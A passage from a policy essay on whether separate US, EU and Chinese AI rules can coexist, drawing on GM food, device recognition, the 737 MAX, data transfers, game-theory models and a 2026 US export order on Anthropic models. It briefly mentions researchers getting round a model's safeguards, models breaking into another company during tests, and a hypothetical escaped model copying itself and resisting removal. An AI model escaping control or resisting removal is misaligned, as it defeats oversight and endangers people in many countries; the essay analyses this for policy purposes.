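Later events support that conclusion. The EU kept its system of approval and labelling, and in 2015 it gave member states more freedom to ban growing GM crops. Canada and Argentina settled their complaints in 2009 and 2010, but *Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products*, a page from the Office of the US Trade Representative, lists the American complaint as pending. The United States won much of its legal case against the EU's rules, but the case changed little.

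Other countries had to consider both markets. Drezner describes an "uneasy stalemate" in which the rest of the world split between American and European rules. According to the UN trade body UNCTAD, the United States told the panel that the EU's moratorium had helped lead some developing countries to restrict GM trade and research. Zambia refused GM maize as food aid during a shortage in 2002, citing health risks and fears for its exports to Europe. But countries didn't always have to choose between growing GM crops and selling to Europe. Argentina grew GM soya and sold large quantities to Europe as animal feed, which the EU allowed once it had approved the variety. Meat from animals that ate the feed needed no GM label. This exception probably helped the division last, since European farmers depended on imported feed.

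The division also survived an accident. In August 2006 American officials announced that an experimental GM rice had turned up in the commercial supply. Its developer had tested it in fields years earlier but never sold it. The EU demanded proof that American long-grain rice was free of it, and American exports to Europe fell sharply. Bayer, which had acquired the developer, later agreed to pay American farmers up to $750 million. The rice resembles an AI model that escapes from a laboratory before release, since the importing country had no role in supervising the experiment. The most important difference between the two fields is that the EU could protect itself from the rice by testing shipments at the port, but could do nothing similar about an AI model that attacked a European hospital over the internet from an American server. Europeans would be exposed even if they had refused to buy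 the model.

### Medical devices

In 1998 the United States and the EU signed a mutual recognition agreement that covered medical devices and several other products. Each side kept its own standards, but European testing bodies would inspect factories against American requirements and could review some low- and medium-risk devices before sale. American bodies would do the equivalent work for the EU.

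The medical device part of the US/EU mutual recognition agreement took effect in December 1998, giving the two sides three years to build confidence in each other's testing bodies. By December 2001 neither side was ready to list any, so they extended the transition by two years, according to *The US/EU Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2002), a joint progress report published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Over the following year, the FDA confirmed that two European bodies, one British and one German, met its criteria. It carried out six joint audits with European auditors, and one European body did two inspections alone. In November 2002 the FDA was still asking American bodies for information about their staff and management, and the device part never came into operation.

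The two systems differed in their requirements and in who did the testing. Private companies had long certified products in Europe, whereas government agencies did most of this work in the United States. An FDA official therefore had to trust testers that were both foreign and of a kind unfamiliar at home. The Congressional Research Service reports that some American officials hoped private testers would be faster and cheaper, while others worried about safety.

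The same agreement covered inspections of drug factories, and that part stalled too. The two sides revived it in 2017, and by July 2019, two decades after the original agreement, the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of all 28 EU member states. This time the FDA relied on government inspectors and assessed each country separately. This is moderately encouraging for governments that want to recognise each other's AI tests, but frontier models are developing too quickly for a process that takes twenty years.

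A much more successful agreement between Switzerland and the EU has been in force since June 2002. It went further than the American one because Swiss rules closely followed European rules. A Swiss hip implant needed only one certificate to be sold in both markets. The agreement covers 20 product sectors that account for 76% of Swiss industrial exports to the EU, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026).

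Recognition ended for most devices on 26 May 2021, when new EU device rules took full effect. The two sides had to update their agreement to cover the new rules, but the EU refused until Switzerland accepted a wider treaty on how their economic agreements should work. The European Commission's *Notice to Stakeholders* (2021) says the EU had offered to keep existing certificates valid until May 2024 at the latest, but the two sides did not agree in time. From 26 May 2021, certificates from Swiss testing bodies no longer counted in the EU, and Swiss manufacturers needed a representative there.

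The EU and Switzerland disagreed about whether Switzerland should have access to the European market without accepting all the obligations that come with it. Nobody had shown that Swiss devices were unsafe. The agreement needed regular updates because device rules change, and each update gave the EU a chance to demand something else. AI rules change much faster, so an agreement to recognise them would create many more such chances.

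The EU could wait because it depended less on the trade in medical devices than Switzerland did. Switzerland sent 46% of its device exports to the EU and bought 54% of its device imports there, but it accounted for only 10% of the EU's imports and 5% of its exports, according to the industry news article *EU-Switzerland*. Walder Wyss' *Supply of medical devices is guaranteed* (2022) describes how Switzerland recognised EU certificates without getting anything in return, to keep its hospitals supplied. Switzerland also lost access to the EU's joint monitoring of devices on the market, which made it harder for Swiss officials to learn quickly about dangerous ones. Ending mutual recognition therefore probably made Swiss patients somewhat less safe.

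The two sides finished negotiating a repair in December 2024 and signed it in March 2026, as part of a package welcomed by the industry association MedTech Europe (2026). Switzerland would have to keep its rules in step with the EU's, but it could take disputes to arbitration. The package takes effect only after Switzerland approves it, according to Chambers' *Mutual recognition of medical devices between the EU and Switzerland* (2026). The Swiss upper house backed it in principle by 29 votes to 15 in September, according to SWI swissinfo.ch's *Swiss Senate gives clear backing to EU treaty package* (2026). The lower house scheduled its debate for a session that began on 30 November. Its committees disagree about whether a referendum should be compulsory, according to Le News' *Swiss parliament split over how to put EU deals to a vote* (2026). A compulsory referendum would require a majority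 of cantons as well as a majority of voters.

A faulty pacemaker harms the patient who has it, so a country that keeps the device out protects its own people almost completely. Keeping out a dangerous AI model offers much less protection.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Countries rely heavily on each other to certify aircraft. The manufacturer's home country normally approves a new design, and other countries validate that approval after a more limited review. An agreement between the United States and the EU has supported this practice since 2011. Golberg's *Giving Regulatory Cooperation a Reality Check* counts aviation among the fields where transatlantic cooperation has worked, unlike the broad 1998 agreement.

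The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and the EU soon validated the approval. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines one crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor. The FAA had not fully understood how powerful the software had become. Boeing employees had done much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, so foreign regulators who trusted the FAA were partly trusting Boeing.

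Regulators mostly continued to follow the FAA after the first crash, but after the second, many grounded the aircraft without waiting for the FAA. On 12 March the FAA said it saw no basis for a grounding, but it gave in and ordered one the next day.

| Regulator | Grounded the aircraft | Cleared it to fly |
|---|---|---|
| China | 11 March 2019 | December 2021 |
| European Union | 12 March 2019 | January 2021 |
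| Canada | 13 March 2019 | January 2021 |
| United States | 13 March 2019 | November 2020 |

The United States was among the last to ground the Boeing 737 MAX and the first to clear it to fly again. European regulators insisted on their own design review and test flights before clearing it. They approved essentially the same repair as the FAA, but the EU and Canada let pilots silence a false stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker, which the FAA did not allow. Chinese airlines did not resume commercial flights until January 2023. China had raised its own safety questions, but it was also in a trade conflict with the United States, and outsiders can't easily tell how much each contributed to the delay.

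The transatlantic agreement stayed in force, and regulators continued to validate each other's approvals, though the Europeans examined American work on critical systems more closely. They could do this because they had kept enough engineers to check the FAA's conclusions. A government that closed its own AI testing team because it trusted a foreign one could not do the same.

Regulators also agreed that the aircraft must not crash, and they could tell when one had. The most important difference from AI, though, is that regulators could ground the aircraft, whereas nobody could withdraw an open-weight model from use. Airlines had fewer than 400 of these aircraft in service, all with known owners, and the world's regulators grounded them within days of the second crash.

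### Personal data

The EU restricts transfers of personal data to countries that don't protect it adequately, and the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. To keep data moving, the European Commission has issued three decisions that treat American companies as protecting data adequately if they promise to follow certain principles. The first, Safe Harbour, dates from July 2000.

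In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, revealed the extent of American electronic surveillance. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, complained that Facebook was sending his data to a country that did not protect it from spies. The European Court of Justice annulled Safe Harbour in October 2015. The Commission approved a replacement, Privacy Shield, in July 2016, and the court annulled that in July 2020. In both cases it found that American surveillance fell short of EU standards for privacy and redress, as WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025) explains. Privacy Shield's ombudsperson for Europeans was not independent enough and could not give intelligence agencies binding orders.

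The current arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework of July 2023, replaced the ombudsperson with a Data Protection Review Court inside the American executive branch. Philippe Latombe, a French politician, challenged the framework, but the EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed his case on 3 September 2025. The court held that American protection need only be "substantially equivalent" to Europe's, not identical, according to Clifford Chance's *Transatlantic data transfers* (2025). It also held that agencies may collect data in bulk without prior authorisation if judges can review the collection afterwards, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *EU General Court Upholds EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework*.

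Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025, asking it to overturn the General Court's judgment and annul the Commission's decision, according to the EU's official notice of the case. The General Court had assessed the framework as it stood in 2023, so it did not consider what the Trump administration had done since. Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, describes the framework as politically fragile and vulnerable to changes in Washington.

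Both governments wanted Safe Harbour and Privacy Shield to continue, but a court that neither government controlled struck them down after a private citizen's legal challenges. Anyone who judged the agreements' stability only by the interests of governments and developers would have missed this danger. If the Commission ever declared American AI testing equivalent to its own, European campaigners could well challenge that decision in court too.

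The annulments disrupted business less than they might have. Companies mostly switched to standard contracts in which the recipient promised to protect the data. These were legally risky, and in May 2023 Ireland's regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion over transfers that relied on them. But companies kept transferring data, and the two governments replaced the first arrangement in nine months and the second in three years, each time trying to fix what the court had criticised.

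The comparison between personal data and AI is weakest on where each comes from. The data come from Europe, so a European regulator can order the company that holds them to stop sending them abroad, but the most capable AI models, and much of the danger from them, come from elsewhere.

### Comparing the cases

The device case contains two quite different arrangements, so it takes up two rows.

| Case | Duration | Visibility of harm | Reach of harm across borders | Ease of separating products | Cause of breakdown |
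|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM food | Since the late 1990s | Low and disputed | Small, mainly through mixed shipments | Possible with tests and labels, at some expense | None so far |
| Devices, US and EU | Signed in 1998, never operated | Moderate, sometimes after years | Mostly patients who receive the device | Easy | Regulators never got enough testing bodies ready |
| Devices, Switzerland and EU | 19 years | Moderate, sometimes after years | Mostly patients who receive the device | Easy | New EU rules and a wider political dispute |
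| Boeing 737 MAX | Deference to the FAA failed after two years; the wider system survived | Very high | Wherever the aircraft flies | One design worldwide, but any country can close its airspace | Two crashes that exposed weak American oversight |
| Personal data | 15 years, then 4, then 3 so far | Low until a leak | Europeans whose data American agencies can reach | Difficult for global services | Court rulings on surveillance |

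The division over GM food is the only one that has not broken down, and the only one in which neither side relied on the other's officials. This suggests that governments can keep separate rules more easily than they can keep recognising each other's. If so, a division over AI would be more likely to last if Washington, Brussels and Beijing each tested models for themselves, even though this would waste effort. But the division over GM food also had other advantages, because farmers and consumers had strong reasons to defend their existing rules, and the food did little visible harm outside the countries that allowed it.

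How easily governments can separate products seems to matter less than one might expect. Devices are the easiest products to keep apart, yet both device arrangements failed. Separating products makes a division possible, but it also makes ending recognition less harmful, at least for the larger side.

Visible harm destroys trust quickly, but it also gives everyone the same evidence. The main regulators disagreed about the 737 MAX for less than a week before they had all grounded it, and most later agreed on a repair. Safe Harbour lasted 15 years partly because Europeans didn't know what American agencies were doing, so an arrangement that lasts is not always successful. AI developers can also keep many failures secret, so a division between AI regimes could look stable for years and then break down suddenly after a leak.

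Mutual dependence may explain how quickly governments repair a break. Airlines on both sides of the Atlantic needed the 737 MAX, and it was flying in Europe again after 22 months. Both economies needed data transfers, and both governments worked to restore them. Switzerland has waited more than five years for a repair because the EU had much less to lose. If so, the United States and the EU would probably repair a broken agreement on AI testing, while a small country might have to accept whatever terms a large one offered.

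None of the cases involves the most worrying possibility, that a product does grave harm in a country that has refused it. They therefore offer little evidence about when a government would stop tolerating a rival's rules and try to change them by force or sanctions.

The five arrangements also prove little about causes. Five features might explain the outcomes: how visible the harm is, how far it reaches, how easily governments can separate products, how often rules change, and how much the two sides need each other. Even if each feature could only be high or low, there would be 32 combinations, and five arrangements can cover at most five. Bach criticised Drezner's theory for relying on a small sample of cases that were still unfolding, and that criticism applies even more strongly here. Every case involves the EU, and most are between friendly governments. China appears only as the slowest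 regulator to clear the 737 MAX. None of these arrangements has yet lasted as long as the Peace of Augsburg, which eventually collapsed.

The cases are also biased towards failures, because lawyers, journalists and political scientists write more about agreements that break than about ones that work. Golberg mentions positive results from transatlantic agreements on marine equipment and organic farming, which have attracted far less attention than the 737 MAX or Schrems's lawsuits. A fair count of how often recognition lasts would include many such agreements.

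## Models, computing power and harm that cross borders

A country can keep a dangerous AI model off its market and still suffer harm from it, because criminals can use the model from abroad and an escaped model can arrive over the internet. This is the basis of the main argument against a stable division:

1. Some harm from AI crosses borders, even into countries that have refused the model responsible.
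2. The least careful regime sets the level of risk for everyone.
3. No government will tolerate a grave risk that another country imposes on it.
4. The more careful governments will therefore try to overturn the division.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but they hold for fewer harms than people tend to assume.

### Which harms travel

If an employer in Texas uses a hiring tool that marks down older applicants, the people harmed are mostly in Texas, and the EU can ban the tool within its own borders without Texas's agreement. The same is true of most AI used in credit scoring or medical devices. Governments could divide authority over these uses for decades without agreeing about them.

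In a cyberattack, the attacker, the model and the victim can be in three different countries. An engineered pathogen would spread more slowly, but it would infect people in countries that had banned the model that helped design it. A model that nobody controls could cause either kind of harm. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests, and a foreign target, such as a hospital in Lyon, would have had no say either.

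| Harm | Can it reach a country that refused the model? | What that country can do alone |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring tool | Hardly | Ban the tool at home |
| Cyberattack | Yes, within seconds | Repair software, monitor networks, keep backups |
| Engineered pathogen | Yes, through travel and trade | Monitor disease, stockpile vaccines and protective equipment |
| Loss of control over a model | Yes, if the model can act online | Little, once the model is loose |

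The argument against stability therefore applies only to a few dangers, roughly those that a common minimum standard would cover, and gives governments no reason to fight over rules for hiring tools.

### The weakest link

Economists have a model for the claim that the least careful regime sets the risk. A *public good* benefits everyone, whether or not they helped pay for it, and economists traditionally measured its supply by adding up each person's contribution. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that some public goods instead follow a *weakest-link* rule, under which everyone gets only as much as the smallest contribution provides.

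His example, retold in Brooks's *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, is a low-lying island called Anarchia. Each inhabitant builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke and floods the whole island, so anyone who builds higher than their neighbour wastes money.

Two countries, one strict and one lax, now take the place of the islanders. Each can choose among three levels of AI safety. The numbers are invented.

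| Level that both countries reach | Benefit to the strict country | Benefit to the lax country | Cost to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 13 | 4 | 6 |

The strict country would like both to reach level 3, which would give it a net benefit of 13 − 6 = 7. The lax country does best at level 1, where its net benefit is 3 − 2 = 1. If the strict country goes to level 3 alone, it still gets only the protection of level 1, for a net benefit of 6 − 6 = 0. It does better to stop at level 1 too, where its net benefit is 6 − 2 = 4, so the lax country's choice sets the level of safety for both.

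Both countries could still do better. At level 2 the strict country would keep 6 and the lax one 0, for a total of 6 instead of 5. If the strict country paid the lax one 1.5 to move up, they would end with 4.5 and 1.5, each 0.5 more than before. The strict country therefore has a reason to bargain as well as to threaten when safety depends on the weakest link.

Hirshleifer drew a fairly hopeful conclusion. With an ordinary public good, people can contribute nothing and enjoy what others provide. Under the weakest-link rule, people who contribute less lower their own protection, so the shortfall tends to be smaller. Brooks reproduces a textbook version in which contributing costs each of two players 1, and each gains 2 only if both contribute. When both do, each ends up with 1, and neither gains by stopping. A lone contributor loses 1, so it is also an equilibrium for neither to contribute.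 Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested the theory on people who moved one after another, and the results strongly supported its prediction that free riding would be lowest under the weakest-link rule. Two governments that both fear an engineered pandemic may mainly need to be confident that the other is also taking precautions.

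This changes if the countries are also racing. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, models rivals who each decide how tightly to restrict a risky technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more useful in their contest, but if any rival loosens them past an unknown point, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of two rivals 100, and winning is worth 20. If both are careful, there is no risk and each has an even chance of winning, so each can expect 10. If one loosens its restrictions, its chance of winning rises to 75%, but both face a 2% risk of catastrophe. It can now expect about 12.7, so it goes ahead. If the other stays careful, it still faces the risk and can expect only 2.9, so it loosens its restrictions too. Each can then expect 7.8, less than the 10 it could expect when both were careful.

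Polborn finds that all the players end up equally reckless, and that only the preferences of the one keenest to win determine how much caution can last. If a small advantage is very likely to decide the contest, they will be extremely reckless even when the prize is trivial compared with the catastrophe. Two rivals can also be more dangerous than five, because with more competitors, slightly relaxing one's precautions is less likely to change who wins. This is worrying for a world with two leading AI powers. But Polborn's players can't pay each other, sign treaties or protect themselves from each other's mistakes, whereas governments can do all three to some extent.

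### When the least careful country matters less

A country's AI rules matter only if it has something dangerous to regulate. If Luxembourg repealed all of its rules, the world would be about as safe as before, because Luxembourg has no frontier developer. The greatest risk comes from the country with the worst combination of capability and carelessness, so a strict government needs to worry about a handful of countries at most. It also has to worry about weak enforcement in countries whose rules are strict on paper.

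Brooks disputes the dyke example. Suppose two people each own half of a square island. Protecting the whole coast takes four lengths of dyke, two for each owner. If one owner builds nothing, the other can still stay dry by adding a third length across the middle. This costs the second owner half as much again, but the neighbour's carelessness no longer exposes them to flooding. The inner dyke corresponds to a country's own defences, such as well-maintained hospital computers and a good system for detecting disease.

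The two owners would still save money by cooperating. If one builds an inner dyke and the other later protects the remaining coast, they build five lengths between them instead of four. Similarly, rival regimes that each defend themselves would probably spend more than regimes that shared a few safety requirements, but the extra spending might be worth it to avoid having to agree.

Most defences work only partly. The correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1985) describes intermediate cases in which the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still help. Suppose the smaller of two contributions is weighted three-quarters and the larger one a quarter. If the lax country contributes 1 and the strict country 3, the level of protection is 1.5, compared with 1 under the pure weakest-link rule. Cybersecurity probably resembles this case. *Transnational public goods*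 (Arce and Sandler, 2001) lists computer viruses among the problems between states that fall short of the extreme cases.

Some protection depends on the most capable country instead. AI Impacts (2016) gives the example of defence against a large asteroid, which one country could provide for everyone and would probably want to. Similarly, if an American developer's model finds a flaw in software used worldwide and the software's maker repairs it, Chinese and European hospitals are safer too. But no country can slow an AI race alone. Slowing a race is closer to nuclear non-proliferation, which AI Impacts classifies as "mutual restraint" and considers difficult because many countries have strong reasons not to hold back.

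### What governments put up with

Governments have long tolerated grave risks from abroad. Each nuclear power could destroy the others' cities, by accident or on purpose, and none has found it worthwhile to disarm a rival by force.

Governments may also not know about a risk. Polborn recounts how scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would not go ahead if the chance was above about three in a million. The calculated figure was slightly lower, so the project continued. Polborn calls such precision "pure fantasy". The United States exposed every country to the risk, and the others could not object because the project was secret. A laboratory testing an unreleased AI model could also expose other countries to a risk they don't know about.

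Even a government that knows about a risk may decide that trying to stop it would do more damage than tolerating it. China and the United States can't coerce each other without serious harm to themselves, so a government is more likely to threaten a weaker country. The government must also believe in the danger, because officials who think that loss of control is science fiction won't risk a trade war to prevent it in another country.

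For these reasons, a government facing a grave risk is more likely to look for easier ways to protect itself first, and to consider coercion if those fail, so the claim that no government will tolerate such a risk is too strong. In 2026 the US government tried to control which foreigners could use American models and which Chinese companies could use American chips, and members of Congress wanted to limit where Americans could use Chinese models. If such restrictions work, governments have less reason to interfere in each other's rules.

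### The June order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners could use it, for defensive work under a programme called Project Glasswing.

Three days later, on a Friday afternoon, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter. Its restrictions applied to every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that evening that the company would need a licence to export or re-export either model, or to transfer it to a foreign national in the United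 States.

The letter threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches. It relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Other specialists doubted that the power applied. People mostly use AI models remotely, and the export regulations do not control remote access.

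Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers that they had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the problem was narrow, and that less capable models already available to the public, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same things. The two sides also gave different accounts of earlier events. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved it.

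The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore suspended both models for everyone, although the order did not require it to cut off Americans. Its other models remained available.

Checking passports at login would not have been enough. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's advice to clients, notes that companies build models into internal tools and agents that send requests automatically. Suppose a company in Ohio uses sales software that passes questions to Fable 5, and one of the company's salespeople is Canadian. The salesperson may never have heard of Fable 5, and Anthropic sees only a request from the software.

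### Europe's reaction

Europeans were angry about being treated as a security risk, and worried about what else Washington could cut off access to. Thomas Regnier, a spokesperson for the European Commission, called the danger "a shared challenge" and said that measures against it should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Ralf Wintergerst, president of the German industry association Bitkom, complained that Germany and Europe depended on the US government's goodwill for the strongest models (News.at).

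The order also halted Anthropic's arrangements to give Mythos 5 to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The EU then had to negotiate with the White House instead of the company, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The British government asked for an exemption and learned that there was "zero chance" of one.

Politicians who agree on little else called for AI sovereignty. *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists the French centrist Gabriel Attal, the French nationalist Jordan Bardella and the Dutch nationalist Geert Wilders among them. French leaders wanted more support for Mistral, and Austria proposed that Europe host Anthropic.

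### How the order ended

The US government eased its controls in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list and the licence requirements, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. International partners in Project Glasswing still had to wait for Mythos 5 while Anthropic negotiated with the government over their access.

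Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that, in return, Anthropic agreed to tell officials about any malicious activity it found, to keep checking for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models. It also promised officials earlier access to powerful new models and computing power for their own research. Anthropic added a filter that it says stops the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks more harmless requests.

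The government could do this again. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told Congress in July that such letters do not need the review by other departments that licence applications go through. The scheme for testing models before release is nominally voluntary, but he added that developers now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow it, according to S&P Global (2026).

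### What the order shows about nationality

The order was aimed at foreigners but cut off every American customer too, which is good evidence that a developer can't divide the users of a public cloud service by nationality overnight. Nationality is a particularly awkward basis for a border because people carry it with them when they move. Anthropic's own laboratory included foreigners, and the AI critic Gary Marcus warned that such orders might persuade Chinese-born researchers to go home (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). They would take their knowledge with them, a spillover that export licences can't prevent.

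But with a year's notice, an AI company could separate its users by checking their identities, as banks do, though users would lose some privacy and the company would lose some business. Lutnick's letter of 26 June also suggests an easier method, approving organisations and making them responsible for their employees. This suits a model with a hundred known users much better than one with hundreds of millions.

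The episode also doesn't prove that Washington wanted to cut Europe off. An analysis published by IAPP argues that officials wanted to deal with a safety problem, and that the ban on foreigners was most likely a side effect of using export controls, the only legal tool available. This is plausible, since the letter named China and Russia and the models became unavailable in America too. But it doesn't explain why Britain, a close ally, had no chance of an exemption. Whatever the motive, the effect on a European hospital that had lost access was much the same.

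Nobody knows whether the order prevented any harm. If Anthropic is right that other models could do the same things, foreigners could still get the same dangerous abilities elsewhere. But Anthropic tested those models itself and had an interest in the result. Officials may also have feared what someone would find next, because only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. In any case, keeping foreigners from using American models protects Americans only from dangers that other countries' models don't also pose.

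### Models that anyone can download

The June order had any effect only because Anthropic kept both models on servers it controlled. A developer can't shut off copies of an open-weight model that others have downloaded. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, a policy paper on the June episode, cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, and describes them as a supply that American export controls can't restrict.

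Many of those models are already used in the United States. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The companies like the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs consider their use a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as an alternative.

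These proposals deal with the risk to people who use a Chinese model, for example if it writes insecure code or has a hidden flaw. A country can avoid much of that risk by not using the model. But banning Chinese open-weight models at an American power company would not stop a criminal in another country from using one to attack the company.

The developer can do more if it acts before it publishes a model's weights. Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October before making the weights public on 4 November. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the removal reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%.

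Removing the material from training makes sense for an open-weight model because users can often strip out safeguards added at the end but can't so easily restore knowledge the model never acquired. Someone with enough skill, data and computing power could still teach the model that knowledge.

The model fails 19% of the test's tasks, about twice the 9.5% it would otherwise have failed. But its predecessor failed 67%, so attackers who switched to the new model still gained a great deal. Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have made. Defenders also lost some ability, because finding a weakness and repairing it require many of the same skills.

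How much this protects other countries depends on which other models are available, since an attacker will pick the best one for the job. If the next-best open-weight model scored 75% on the same test, Moonshot's decision would lower the best available score from 90.5% to 81%. If another laboratory published one that scored 92%, the decision would achieve almost nothing. Moonshot's restraint probably matters more than most developers' would, because *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that its Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on a general index of capabilities on 3 December.

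Moonshot's decision is still encouraging for anyone who wants a lasting division, because a Chinese developer reduced a danger to foreigners without a treaty. Moonshot's customers and the Chinese government also benefit from safer software, so the decision is the kind of precaution that Sheehan expects countries to take for their own sake. But a developer can reverse a voluntary decision in its next model, particularly if customers start to prefer a rival that hasn't made the same sacrifice.

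### Computing power

Chips are easier to stop at a border than models, because they are physical objects and few companies make the best ones. But when American export controls kept Nvidia's most advanced chips out of China, Chinese laboratories could still use them by renting computing power from data centres in other countries.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). Because the rule applies to the chips, it gives the US government more control than it had in June, when it tried to apply export law to people sending questions to a model. By early December Congress was considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill.

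The rule could have a large effect. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to such data centres entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). But restricting access to computing power mostly affects future models. Anyone who has downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro can keep running it, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training one.

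The rule is also poorly targeted as a safety measure, because it slows all Chinese developers, including careful ones such as Moonshot, which weakened its own model's hacking skills. Slower releases could give defenders more time to repair their software. But they could also convince Chinese officials that the United States wants to hold China back whatever its developers do about safety, and those officials would then have less reason to ask developers for restraint.

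The rule creates a problem for third countries too. A data centre company in Abu Dhabi that wants American chips may now have to turn away Chinese customers or ask Washington for permission to serve them, although neither the building nor the customer is American. This decision belongs to the Emirates if governments divide authority by where the computing power is, and to the United States if they divide it by who makes the chips. Washington is in effect insisting on the second approach, and can do so as long as nobody else makes chips that are nearly as good.

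### Containing the worst harms

Borders therefore can't fully contain AI, but a division can survive if what gets through does less harm than a fight over the rules would. The small model used earlier to define stability shows how much containment might achieve. After two years of doubling, the strict bloc was suffering harm of 8 a year and could end it by coercion at a cost of 4. If it could instead spend 1.5 a year on defences that stopped three-quarters of the harm, the remaining harm would be 2 and its total burden 3.5. Since that is less than the cost of coercion, it would leave the other bloc alone.

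A year later the harm would double again, to 16. The same defences would let through 4, bringing the total cost to 5.5, and coercion would be cheaper. To keep the peace for another year, the bloc would have to stop about 85% of the harm for the same money. Containment can preserve a division for a long time only if defences improve about as fast as the models.

For cyberattacks, that means getting good defensive tools to people in other countries before attackers have something comparable. The June order did the opposite by cutting off ENISA along with everyone else. According to the German Marshall Fund, more than 100 American and allied security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Washington would understandably hesitate to give a model like Mythos 5 to Chinese defenders, who might pass it to Chinese hackers, but it could share the repairs instead. An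 American developer that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it to whoever maintains the software, and users in every country can then install the corrected version without access to the model.

To guard against pathogens, governments can watch for unusual outbreaks and require companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Screening is itself partly a weakest-link problem, since a terrorist can order from a country that doesn't screen. A strict country would therefore want others to screen too, but this is a much smaller demand than asking them to adopt its AI rules.

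Each regime would have to require its developers to test open-weight models for the most dangerous abilities before publishing them, and to hold back or weaken any model that failed. Closed models need good protection against theft, because a thief could publish their weights.

Governments would also need help from allies to keep dangerous abilities within a group of countries. The German Marshall Fund points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea control important parts of the chip supply chain, so American export controls on frontier AI can't work without them. It considers the existing international export control groups too slow, because they have many members and decide by consensus. It proposes a transatlantic working group to settle disputes like the one in June before they do damage. The working group would help the allies keep dangerous abilities among themselves,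 though Beijing could easily see it as a plan to contain China.

Loss of control is the hardest case because a country may have no way to defend itself within its own borders. If a model could copy itself onto computers in twenty countries and resist removal, strict laws in one country would give that country very little protection. Governments would have to contain the danger in the laboratory, with testing during training, secure computers and someone with the authority to stop an experiment. They would also need to warn each other quickly when something went wrong, and data centres would have to be ready to shut down an escaped model found on their machines.

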